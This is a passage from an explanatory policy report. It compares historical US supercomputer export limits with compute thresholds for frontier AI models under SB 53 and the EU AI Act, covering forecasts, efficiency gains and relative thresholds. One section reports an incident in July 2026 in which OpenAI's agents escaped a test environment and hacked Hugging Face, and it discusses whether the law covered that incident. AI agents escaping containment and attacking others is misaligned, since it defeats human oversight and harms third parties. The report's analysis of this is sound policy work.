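| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | A machine of 26,000 MTOPS due in early 2001 |
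| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | President Clinton saw no meaningful standard, but a 1998 law required controls |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Servers with 32 Intel Itanium chips, due within months |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | A new measure, and the spread of powerful clusters abroad |

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports seven revisions since 1993 and a nearly thousandfold increase in the limit, from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS. That is about ten doublings in ten years.

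At any given time, an exporter could calculate a machine's score and compare it with the limit. The calculation was awkward, but the main problem was that officials had to keep choosing a new limit, usually by looking at which machines were about to go on sale.

The August 2000 limit is the clearest example. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), officials expected a computer of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, so they set the limit slightly higher, at 28,000. The New York Times (1999) reported that the computer industry had proposed the July 1999 limit of 12,300 MTOPS.

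When auditors asked why the 1996 military limit on computer exports was only 2,000 MTOPS, officials could not explain or document the choice, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998). The 1996 limits relied on a Stanford University study, which had concluded that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already available around the world. The limits still had large effects. Export licences for computers fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997.

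An exact limit could also rest on a wrong forecast of the market. The government justified the 190,000 limit by saying that ten named companies would be selling 32-chip Itanium servers in early 2002. By May, Unisys was the only one of the ten making such a machine.

### When desktop computers caught up

By the summer of 1999, a desktop computer with Intel's Pentium III chip could reach about 1,300 MTOPS, more than six times the 1992 limit, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*. A machine with two of these chips could exceed the 2,000 MTOPS limit for military buyers, and Intel expected to release a chip above 5,000 MTOPS the following year.

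Officials mostly kept ordinary computers out of scope by raising the limits in time. McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktops in 2004 at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, far below the 190,000 limit then in force. If the 1992 limit had still applied, those desktops would have been at 30 to 60 times the limit.

The government didn't always update its export limits on computing power fast enough. Apple launched its Power Mac G4 desktop in the summer of 1999, and the government banned its export to 50 countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban*. Apple boasted in an advertisement that the government had classified a personal computer as a weapon.

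The advertisement exaggerated, and TechJunkie points out that the G4 was never classified as a weapon. "Ban" is probably too strong as well. Under the 1998 law, exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to about 50 countries, and they needed a licence if an agency objected. Clinton had already announced a higher limit, but Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40* explains that it didn't take effect until early 2000. For a few months, a rule about supercomputers restricted exports of a desktop sold in shops, even though the government had already decided the limit was too low.

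An automatic adjustment might have prevented this. The White House wanted to tie the limits to chips that sold in the hundreds of thousands each month, but the Arms Control Association reports that the Defense Department refused to accept automatic indexing. The department had reason to be cautious, because a chip that sells well can still be harmful.

### Widely available and still useful for weapons

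According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter plane, with a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS. In 1999, a Pentium III desktop was faster. The Cray's speed had become ordinary, but that speed was still just as useful for designing a fighter.

A computer could become more useful to a weapons programme without getting faster. GAO's 1998 report describes a Department of Energy study of how countries might use fast computers in nuclear work. The study found that India and Pakistan might make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS after their nuclear tests that May, because the tests had given them data to work with.

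The limits rose anyway, and the government gave little attention to what the faster machines could do. A study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, including 47 between 20,000 and 28,000. GAO found that the August 2000 report justifying the new limit to Congress included only 22 applications.

Officials could reply that restricting something a rival can get elsewhere is pointless. By 2000, people had linked uncontrolled computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. The State Department used this argument to defend the 2002 increase. But the Defense Department had concluded in an October 2001 analysis that a cluster was less capable than a single high-performance machine, so the argument was weaker than it looked from MTOPS scores alone.

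The fixed number obscured a disagreement about what the limit was for. It could be set at the speed at which computers became dangerous, or at the speed at which the United States could still keep them from other countries. In 1992, when supercomputers were rare, one number could serve both purposes reasonably well. By 2000 the two purposes required very different numbers, and officials mostly based the limit on what the United States could still keep from other countries.

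AI laws could face a similar choice. If the aim is to watch the leading developers, 10^26 becomes too low once many others pass it. If the aim is to find models that could help someone build a weapon, the spread of such models is no reason to raise the threshold, because each one is still as dangerous. The threshold might even need to fall as training methods improve, since developers could reach the same ability with less compute.

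### Replacing the measure

The measure itself also went out of date, so changing the number repeatedly was not enough. In its 2000 report, GAO found that MTOPS depended almost entirely on a chip's clock speed and ignored how quickly the computer could fetch data from memory or move it between chips. Two machines with equal performance could therefore get different scores. Some people defended MTOPS as better than having no common standard, and critics who wanted to count chips instead couldn't agree on what counted as one processor.

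The Commerce Department dropped MTOPS in April 2006, following an agreement among 40 countries the previous December. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gives the reasons. The old formula counted arithmetic on short numbers, which cheap chips could by then do very quickly for video and sound. Counting it could overstate a machine's ability at scientific work by up to a factor of two. The formula also did not distinguish clusters of ordinary chips from vector machines, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and were more valuable for military research.

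The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only arithmetic on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more. It multiplies a machine's peak speed by 0.9 if the machine uses vector processors and by 0.3 if it doesn't. The result is in weighted teraflops (a teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations per second). At the limit of 0.75, a machine with vector processors could have a peak speed of about 0.83 teraflops, while one without them could reach 2.5.

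The weights also depend on when officials chose them. The Bureau calls 0.3 a rough approximation of how the two kinds of machine compared on a range of tasks. If later machines without vector processors were more efficient, the same weight would be too low.

The ratio between the old unit and the new one depended on the chip's design, so no single conversion factor worked for every chip. To convert some of its smaller limits, the Bureau found a chip that scored about the same as the old limit, calculated its score in the new unit and rounded up. A limit of 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of an Intel 386 from the 1980s, became 0.00001 weighted teraflops. A different chip with the same score in the old unit might have produced a different limit.

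Officials also found that they had forgotten to update a rule about processing licence applications, which made an exception for controlled computers of 500 MTOPS or less. The Bureau said the general control level had been at least 2,000 MTOPS since 1998, so for years no controlled computer had been slow enough to qualify. The exception stopped covering any computers because officials had raised the control level above 500 MTOPS, unlike the 10^26 category, which was empty in 2023 because no released model had reached it.

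The purpose of the limit remained unsettled under the new measure. The President sent Congress a justification for the 0.75 figure in February 2006, but GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) concluded that the justification didn't fully address what the 1998 law required. Governments have since raised the new limit too.

### How far the comparison goes

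The export limits applied to a computer's speed, whereas AI thresholds apply to the total number of operations used in training, so one of the old loopholes matters much less. A buyer could get round the export limits by linking a hundred small computers that were each legal to export. Spreading a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations over a hundred data centres does not reduce the total.

A limit on a computer's speed also restricts less than it seems to. A 1,000 MTOPS computer can often do in ten days what a 10,000 MTOPS computer does in one, so a buyer who can wait may not need the faster machine. Running a slower computer for longer doesn't help a developer avoid a limit on total compute.

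The prices are also very different. Desktop computers owned by ordinary people crossed the old export limits within a few years. Even if the price per operation halved every two years, a training run that costs $140 million today would cost about $4.4 million in ten years, which many start-ups could afford but a household couldn't. AI thresholds are therefore likely to cover more companies over time without ever covering households.

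The AI thresholds may also be slower to change than the export limits were, so a number that everyone agrees is wrong could stay in force much longer than it did for the Power Mac. The President could raise the export limits by sending Congress a report and waiting, at first for six months and later for 60 days. The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new act, but California's Department of Technology can only recommend a change, which the legislature must then pass.

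An outdated threshold does less damage to a reporting requirement than to an export control. Export licensing is meant to keep machines from certain buyers, so it achieves little once those buyers can get similar machines elsewhere. A safety report on an AI model can still be useful when many other companies have similar models, provided the model is dangerous enough to be worth reporting on.

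## How far have the fixed lines and the most capable models come apart?

A fixed compute threshold can both cover ordinary models as computing gets cheaper and miss some of the best models as training methods improve. Most of the evidence for these problems comes from forecasts or from companies with a stake in the rules.

### How many models are above the lines?

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will have passed each threshold by the end of 2028. The table compares these forecasts with the number of publicly available models above each threshold in April 2025, which the paper takes from Epoch AI's estimates.

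| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | End of 2028, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Kumar and Manning started with the total amount of computing that the world will use for AI. Past data suggested that this total grows by a factor of 6.3 a year, while another researcher forecast a factor of 3.4. They gave the forecast three times as much weight, which produces a factor of about 4.1, and they admit that the weighting is subjective.

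Next they assumed that training released models takes 40% of this compute in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments, answering users and other work.

Finally, they divided the training share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of all training compute, or 1.2 × 10^26 operations. That would be enough for about six models at 2 × 10^25 operations each. When total training compute grows fourfold a year and the threshold stays fixed, even training runs much smaller than the largest eventually cross it.

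The forecast uses a database that includes only "notable" models, such as those with more than 1,000 citations or a training cost above $1 million. Kumar and Manning therefore expect their medians to be somewhat low. But they also count models that companies release only in China, which European and American laws wouldn't cover.

Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. This fits Kumar and Manning's forecast fairly well but doesn't independently confirm it, because they used Epoch AI's data.

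Both forecasts count models, but many of the laws' duties fall on companies. If fifteen developers produced 81 models above 10^26, a regulator would have fifteen risk frameworks to read. California's revenue test could reduce that number further.

The forecasts are hard to check because leading developers rarely publish how much compute they use. The April 2026 report that tens of models would soon pass the European threshold of 10^25 suggests that the number above it was still growing, but that report was also a prediction.

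### Strong models below the line

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. He said that some were far below that figure, and that the models under it included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capability. He also said that people generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses.

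If he is right, California's definition of a frontier model excludes some models that almost everyone in the field would call frontier models. For a law that relies on reports, missing such models is worse than covering too many.

However, McCandlish gave no total for any particular model and didn't explain which operations he had counted. That choice alone can determine whether a model is above or below the line. Anthropic also releases small, cheap models as well as large ones, so even if most of its models are below the line, the few above it could be the most capable.

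Training even one of those few models makes a company a frontier developer in California, so SB 53 would still cover Anthropic with most of its models below the line. But the duties that apply to each model separately, such as the report on each new release, wouldn't apply to the models below it.

The disclosure also casts some doubt on the forecasts. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year. If most of the company's models still take fewer than 10^26 operations to train, much of that money probably goes to experiments and answering users instead of bigger training runs. Kumar and Manning assumed developers would keep dividing compute among models roughly as they had before 2024. If other companies now behave like Anthropic, fewer models will cross 10^26 than Kumar and Manning predicted.

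### Was the Hugging Face attack outside the line?

McCandlish argued that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had already left one serious incident outside regulation. In that incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models.

California seems to have had a different reason for treating the attack as outside SB 53. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said it didn't meet the law's "reporting threshold". That phrase could refer to compute, but CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes the gap to the law's high bar for incidents, which it describes as requiring deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. (This leaves out the clause on deceptive behaviour, which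 doesn't require anyone to be hurt.)

Both explanations could be true. The law's incident reports cover only frontier models, so an attack by a model trained with less than 10^26 operations doesn't count, however severe. An attack by a model above that threshold counts only if it is one of the four kinds of incident listed in the statute. Without OpenAI's compute figures, outsiders can't tell whether the threshold, as well as the list of incidents, excluded the attack.

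Governor Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws that September. California's Government Operations Agency released the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Its recommendations would need the legislature's approval.

According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the report recommends that companies report any loss of control over a model, even if no one is hurt. The deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* summarizes these changes as broader and faster incident reporting, and its list of recommendations doesn't include a lower compute threshold.

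Broader incident reporting would cover a similar attack only if the model responsible was already above the compute threshold, or if the state also lowered the threshold. The episode is therefore good evidence that SB 53's list of incidents was too narrow, but much weaker evidence that the 10^26 threshold was too high.

### How fast the same ability gets cheaper

Gains in algorithmic efficiency are one reason a strong model might stay below a fixed compute threshold. Researchers find better ways to choose data, arrange a model's parameters and adjust them during training, so a later model can match an earlier one's ability with fewer operations.

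Suppose that each year the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g. If it took C operations at the start, then after t years it takes:

C / g^t

Estimates of g mostly range from about 3 to 6, but they are very uncertain. The highest figure here comes from a LessWrong post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. "Catch-up" progress is a fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model's capabilities, which is the kind of progress that matters for a fixed threshold.

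No model released by the end of 2023 had taken 10^26 operations to train, but the table shows how the cost of matching such a model would have changed.

| Year | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2024 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2025 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 2026 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

At either of the usual rates, a model with that ability would be below both the European and Californian thresholds by 2026.

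The last column is hard to believe, because a single A100 chip running at its rated speed could perform 4.6 × 10^20 operations in about two and a half weeks, and nobody seems to be matching the best models of 2023 with so little compute. A rate of 60 might hold for some abilities over a short period, but it can't have been the general rate for three years. In the discussion of the post, someone defending the analysis against one criticism concedes that its results cover a very wide interval and are sensitive to choices that shouldn't matter much.

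People also disagree about what belongs in an efficiency estimate. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* disputes a claim that system improvements, such as better ways of spreading work across chips, had given gains of up to 20-fold. It puts the gain at about twofold, because the share of peak speed that chips reach in large runs has varied by less than a factor of two in six years.

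This dispute matters less than it seems for a compute threshold, because keeping chips busier saves time and money without reducing the number of operations needed to train a model. An estimate of how fast the dollar cost of training falls will therefore overstate how fast models can drop below a threshold measured in operations.

The usual rates make part of McCandlish's claim plausible. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations in 2025. A developer would need a fivefold improvement in efficiency to match it with 10^26, which takes about 18 months if g is 3 and 11 months if g is 6. By the end of 2026, a model as good as Grok 4 could quite easily be below California's line.

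The claim about models at the frontier of 2026 is harder to explain. If rival companies' best models take about 10^27 operations to train, as some people estimate, a Claude model that matches them with fewer than 10^26 must be more than ten times as efficient. That is a lead of at least two years if g is 3, or about 16 months if g is 6. Anthropic thinks it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though McCandlish acknowledged that the company can't see their data. A lead that long would be surprising in an industry where researchers often change employers. It might be smaller if McCandlish left out some kinds of training, if the Claude models that match the best rival models are the ones above the line, or if the estimate of 10^27 is too high for most rivals.

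McCandlish also expects AI systems to speed up this research as they do more of it themselves, so abilities could improve faster even if training runs stopped growing. A threshold on the size of one run wouldn't reflect that change. The California review proposes a different compute measure for it. According to Wiblin, companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the part they use for AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that part. The cap could be a precise percentage, but it would still depend on how the law defined AI research, and Wiblin points out that the definition would have to prevent companies from getting around the cap by relabelling the work.

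### Borrowed ability and longer answers

Distillation lets a developer avoid repeating expensive training that someone else has done. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model with about 1.5 billion parameters that it had trained on answers from its much larger R1. DeepSeek reported that the smaller model solved 28.9% of the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

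The small model's pre-training took about 2 × 10^23 operations by the standard formula. Kumar and Manning list GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25, or roughly 200 times as many. The comparison makes the small model look more capable than it was overall, because it specialized in mathematics and GPT-4o could do far more. But a regulator worried about one dangerous skill may not care much whether a model is bad at everything else.

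Maldonado adds two ways to reuse an existing model. Pruning removes parameters that contribute little, and sparse upcycling turns a dense model into a sparse one with more parameters, without retraining it from scratch.

A developer can also use more compute during inference, when the model answers a question. For example, the model can write out a long chain of reasoning, or attempt a problem a hundred times and pick the best attempt. Neither changes the model's parameters, so neither adds to its training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the AI Act, President Biden's order and the emerging British rules, and finds that none of their compute thresholds covers inference.

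The compute a model uses to answer a question can be small compared with the compute used to train it. Suppose a model has 10^11 parameters and was trained on 10^13 tokens, which takes about 6 × 10^24 operations. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^14 operations. A hundred attempts of 10,000 tokens each would take 2 × 10^17, which is a thousand times as much as the short answer but a thirty-millionth of the training compute.

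A company with millions of users could not afford to spend a thousand times more on every answer, but someone who needs one very good answer, such as a plan for a cyberattack, easily could. Extra compute at inference therefore weakens training thresholds most in the rare, high-stakes cases that the laws are about.

Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a model that reasons for longer. These figures are illustrative, and Ansari doesn't measure how much training compute longer reasoning can replace. The amount probably varies by task. Repeated attempts help a great deal when it is easy to check which one worked, as with a computer program, and much less when it isn't.

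The computing available for long answers is also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing could therefore do nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. These figures measure capacity rather than use, but the growth makes long reasoning cheaper for everyone, including users of models below the thresholds.

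Inference also complicates tests of capability. The same model can fail a task when it has a minute to answer and pass when it has a day, so a tester has to decide how much inference to allow.

### Was Hooker right about compute?

In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker made an early, influential case against these thresholds. As Ansari summarises it, she argued that they were shortsighted because they ignored improvements at inference and assumed a stable relationship between training compute and capability. She thought the relationship between compute and risk was also unstable, and that more compute didn't always mean more risk.

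There was already good evidence that models trained with equal compute could differ in capability. In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about as much compute as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters but trained on more than four times as much text, and it scored 67.6% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 60% for Gopher.

The study by Mertens and colleagues partly supports Hooker. Among models released before April 2025, compute was a weak guide to scores across the whole field but a good one among the best models, where it was a better guide than her argument suggests. Ansari now calls it "empirically false at the frontier" that training compute determines capability. That is true if "determines" means that nothing else matters, but compute can still be a useful indicator when other factors also matter.

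More recent evidence came from a debate about a possible replacement for compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on a speed limit based on pre-training loss, the prediction error a model reaches in its initial training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on 4 December 2026 with figures that IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reproduces. The capability scores are from Anthropic's internal version of an Epoch AI index.

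| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pre-training loss but very different scores. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored well below o3, so a limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Kaplan attributes such differences to large-scale reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable without changing its pre-training loss. Scores also rose from 130 to 140 across three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, while the loss hardly changed.

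These figures are strong evidence against counting only pre-training, which Heim and Koessler favoured in 2024. They are weaker evidence against California's threshold, because SB 53 includes reinforcement learning in the total. Counting all the training might rank o3 above GPT-4.5, but the totals aren't public.

Hooker's claim that the relationship would be unstable has held up well. How much this weakens the thresholds depends on how much compute the strongest models below the line actually used, and the main new evidence on that is McCandlish's brief statement.

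### The dispute over 10^25

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November to a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations. He said it was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations of leading frontier models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He argued that the rule would cover developers of less capable systems, and that well-funded companies could absorb its costs more easily than small ones.

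The two sides are comparing 10^25 with different things.

| | Sacks | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Compares 10^25 with | The compute of the largest leading models | The compute that an efficient developer needs for a highly capable model |
| Figure | About 10^27 | Below 10^26 for some frontier models |
| Conclusion | The line is far too low | The old line of 10^26 is too high |

Both comparisons could be accurate. If one company needs 10^27 operations to reach the frontier and another needs 9 × 10^25, then a threshold of 10^25 is a hundredth of the first figure and about a ninth of the second. Whether a threshold is "low", like whether a training run is "small", depends on what it is compared with.

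Sacks is right that fixed costs hurt more on smaller projects. At the chip price used earlier, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million. The earlier example's $200,000 report would add 1.4%, and its $2 million audit would add 14%, which could easily change a company's plans.

But the proposal McCandlish described applies to large developers. If a federal law had a revenue test like California's, it would exempt a start-up with a $14 million model and few customers, and Sacks's objection would be much weaker. The objection would still apply to a start-up that had grown past the revenue limit or been bought by a large company. Its strength also depends on the duties imposed. In *AI #173*, the blogger thezvi called the obligations in Anthropic's June proposals "not ambitious".

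Lowering a compute threshold tenfold might only roughly double the number of models it covers. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26. The true ratio is probably somewhat higher, because their database is more likely to miss smaller models. Applying the rule only to large developers would also change the ratio.

If efficiency keeps improving, even a threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually be too high to cover models as capable as those of 2026. An ability that now takes 10^27 operations to train would take fewer than 10^25 in a little over four years if efficiency triples each year, and in about two and a half years if it increases sixfold each year.

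Both sides have something to gain. Anthropic already employs people to write safety reports, so requiring them would cost it less than a rival starting from nothing. Its claim to train more efficiently than its competitors is also good advertising. However, McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, since it would cover more Claude models, and that publishing information about its compute puts Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage.

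Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in start-ups benefit when rules leave small companies alone. His position also fits the politics of the administration he served in, which opposed most AI regulation. His arithmetic is right if the leading models take 10^27 operations to train, and Anthropic's argument is right if some of its best models take fewer than 10^26. Both figures are hard to check while companies keep their training totals secret. Anthropic could settle whether its own claim is right by publishing the total for each Claude model and the rule it used to count.

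## Would a threshold that moves with the leading models work better?

Sacks and Anthropic disagreed about 10^25 partly because they compared it with different training runs. With a relative threshold, the law specifies the comparison. The earlier rule, for example, covers any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run to date.

This one-tenth rule is precise but openly depends on context, which affects both the choice of number and whether the law covers a given model on a given day.

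### Relative definitions already in use

Kumar and Manning call thresholds that move with the leading models "frontier-connected thresholds". In their example, a regulator identifies the largest existing model and, for the next three months, applies extra requirements to any new model at least a tenth its size.

Other definitions compare models by capability instead of training compute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts general-purpose AI as frontier if it performs "no more than a year behind" the best. The safety commitments that 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 cover models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of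 the most advanced ones. The EU defines high-impact capabilities in much the same way.

| Source | What it compares | How far behind a model can be |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | Training compute | A factor of ten |
| Frontier Model Forum | Performance | It must beat models that are at least a year old |
| Brundage and colleagues | Performance | One year |
| Seoul commitments | Capabilities | No distance stated |

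The two definitions with a one-year lag can disagree if progress stalls. Suppose the best model has been in wide use for 14 months, no other model has beaten it, and a new model exactly matches it. Brundage and colleagues would count the new model as frontier because it isn't behind the state of the art, but the Forum wouldn't because it doesn't outperform the older model.

If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold each year, a run with a tenth of the largest run's compute is about 20 months behind. A run one year behind would have a quarter of the largest run's compute.

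Only the compute rule is precise. A model could be three months behind the leaders at programming and 18 months behind at biology, and "a year behind" doesn't specify how to combine the two.

### How many models would it cover?

The best argument for a relative threshold is that it could cover about the same number of models every year. Kumar and Manning forecast that the one-order-of-magnitude rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models in each year from 2025 to 2028. Across those years, their 90% intervals reach as low as 6 and as high as 35. A threshold of half an order of magnitude would cover a median of 6 to 8 models a year, and one and a half orders would cover 20 to 24.

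By comparison, their medians for the fixed 10^25 threshold imply about 48 new models in 2028 alone. The EU's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A team that size could examine 15 new models a year much more thoroughly than 48.

The forecast also fits a recommendation by Erben and colleagues, in their report for the European Commission's research centre, to use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They think this works better than tracking a particular level of capability, because efficiency improvements keep changing how much compute that level requires.

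A rough calculation shows why the number stays steady. Suppose developers use a total of T operations in a year to train the models they release, and the largest run takes a share s of that total. In Kumar and Manning's central case, about 90% of the total goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest. If those models are on average a fraction a of the largest one's size, their number is:

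N ≈ 0.9T / (a × sT) = 0.9 / (a × s)

The total cancels out, so N stays the same even if the compute used to train models worldwide quadruples every year. If a is 30% and s is 20%, N is 15.

But s doesn't cancel out. The largest model took about 46% of the year's training compute in 2020 and about 10% in 2024. With a still at 30%, the formula gives about 7 models for 2020 and 30 for 2024. Kumar and Manning's data show 7 for 2020, and their median for 2024 is 31. (The 30% is only an illustration, so the close match is partly luck.)

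The stable forecast therefore assumes that the leader's share won't change much. The rule would cover many more models if a dozen companies caught up with the leader, and if one company pulled far ahead, it might cover only that company's models.

Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023. All four actual counts fell within their 90% intervals, but the test is weaker than it sounds.

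| Year | Actual number | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7 | 12 | 5–24 |
| 2021 | 19 | 9 | 5–34 |
| 2022 | 16 | 9 | 4–28 |
| 2023 | 11 | 9 | 5–35 |

The intervals are wide, and in 2021 the actual number was about twice the median. The method was also fitted to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes all four test years.

Their database omits models that aren't notable, but this matters less here than for low fixed thresholds, because a model close to the largest is likely to be expensive or famous enough to be included. They emphasize the full range more than the median, which is sensible because a regulator that hired enough people for 15 models could have to handle 35.

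### A model that drops out

The table below applies the one-tenth rule in three periods. GPT-4 and Grok 4 are the largest training runs in the first two, according to published estimates, and the largest run in the third is hypothetical. In this example, a company releases a model trained with 10^26 operations in the second period.

| Period | Largest run | Line | Is the 10^26 model covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
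| First | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^24 | Not released yet |
| Second | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Third | 5 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 | No |

The model falls below the threshold in the third period because another company trained a bigger one. Its parameters haven't changed, so if it could help someone make a nerve agent in the second period, it still can.

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, California's legislators find that models from smaller companies or "behind the frontier" may in the future pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation.

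How much the change matters depends on the duty. If the company had to publish a report when it released the model, it has already done so. But if it has to report safety incidents for as long as people use the model, that duty would end while the model was still dangerous.

A law could prevent this by fixing a model's status at release. Then the 10^26 model would stay covered in the third period, but a new model trained with the same compute would be exempt. The new model would probably be more capable, because training methods would have improved.

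*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes another option. The law could define frontier models as those that regulators don't yet understand well, so a model would leave the category once they had become familiar with its abilities and risks. Similarly, American chemical law counts a substance as "new" if it isn't on the Environmental Protection Agency's list of substances that companies make or have made in the United States.

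Officials' understanding of a model is a better reason to lift the duties attached to it than a rival's spending. But deciding whether officials understand a model is harder than checking whether a chemical is on a list. A well-understood model can also be dangerous, so dangerous models would still need some other rule.

### Rivals' secrets

Under a relative threshold, a developer needs to know the size of the largest training run anyone has completed as well as its own, and the leading companies rarely publish how much compute they use. If the threshold is a tenth of the largest run, and outsiders estimate that run at 5 × 10^26 operations but could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the threshold could be anywhere from 2.5 × 10^25 to 10^26 operations.

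A regulator could solve most of this by keeping a confidential register. Developers would report their compute totals to the regulator, which would publish only the resulting threshold. The EU has the beginnings of such a register, since providers must already notify the Commission about models above 10^25 FLOP.

But publishing the exact line would reveal the size of the largest run, because anyone could multiply the line by ten. The regulator could instead round the line down to a power of ten. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the line would drop from 5 × 10^25 to 10^25, and rivals would learn only that the largest run was between 10^26 and 10^27. The rule would then cover models trained with as little as a fiftieth of the largest run's compute, rather than a tenth.

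A register also contains only what companies report. A foreign developer or a military laboratory might have trained a bigger model in secret, so the law would have to refer to the largest *reported* run. Any error in the leader's count would also carry over to everyone else's threshold, which would be 30% too high if the leader's total were.

### Depending on someone else's training run

Under a relative threshold, one company's training run can change another company's duties. Suppose a developer has to hire a safety team and pay for an audit because its model is above the threshold. A month later, a rival finishes a training run ten times the size of the previous record. The threshold rises above the developer's model, and the developer no longer has to keep the team or commission audits.

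If the law ties the threshold to the largest run to date, the threshold can't fall, so a new run can free other companies from their duties but can't impose duties on them. A threshold tied to the largest model currently on sale would be less predictable, because it would drop when the leader retired its biggest model. Companies that had deliberately stayed below the old threshold could then find themselves above the new one.

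Delaying when each change takes effect would help. A regulator could calculate the threshold every December and apply it throughout the following year, so that developers would know it before they started training. During that year, it would work like a fixed threshold.

A delay in updating the threshold makes it cover more models, but the effect is fairly small. If the largest runs grow fourfold in a year, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run ends the year at a fortieth. That range is slightly wider than one and a half orders of magnitude, for which Kumar and Manning's median was 20 to 24 models, compared with 14 to 16 for one order of magnitude. With updates every three months, as in their example, the threshold would fall only to about a fourteenth.

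California's law includes requirements that favor a relative threshold and others that count against it. The California Department of Technology must recommend definitions that cover models at the frontier, which favors a relative threshold because the frontier moves. But the department must also consider whether developers can tell before training whether the law will apply, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can check it. A relative threshold does worse than a fixed one on all three, though announcing the threshold annually would reduce the difference.

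### The same number, but not the same risk

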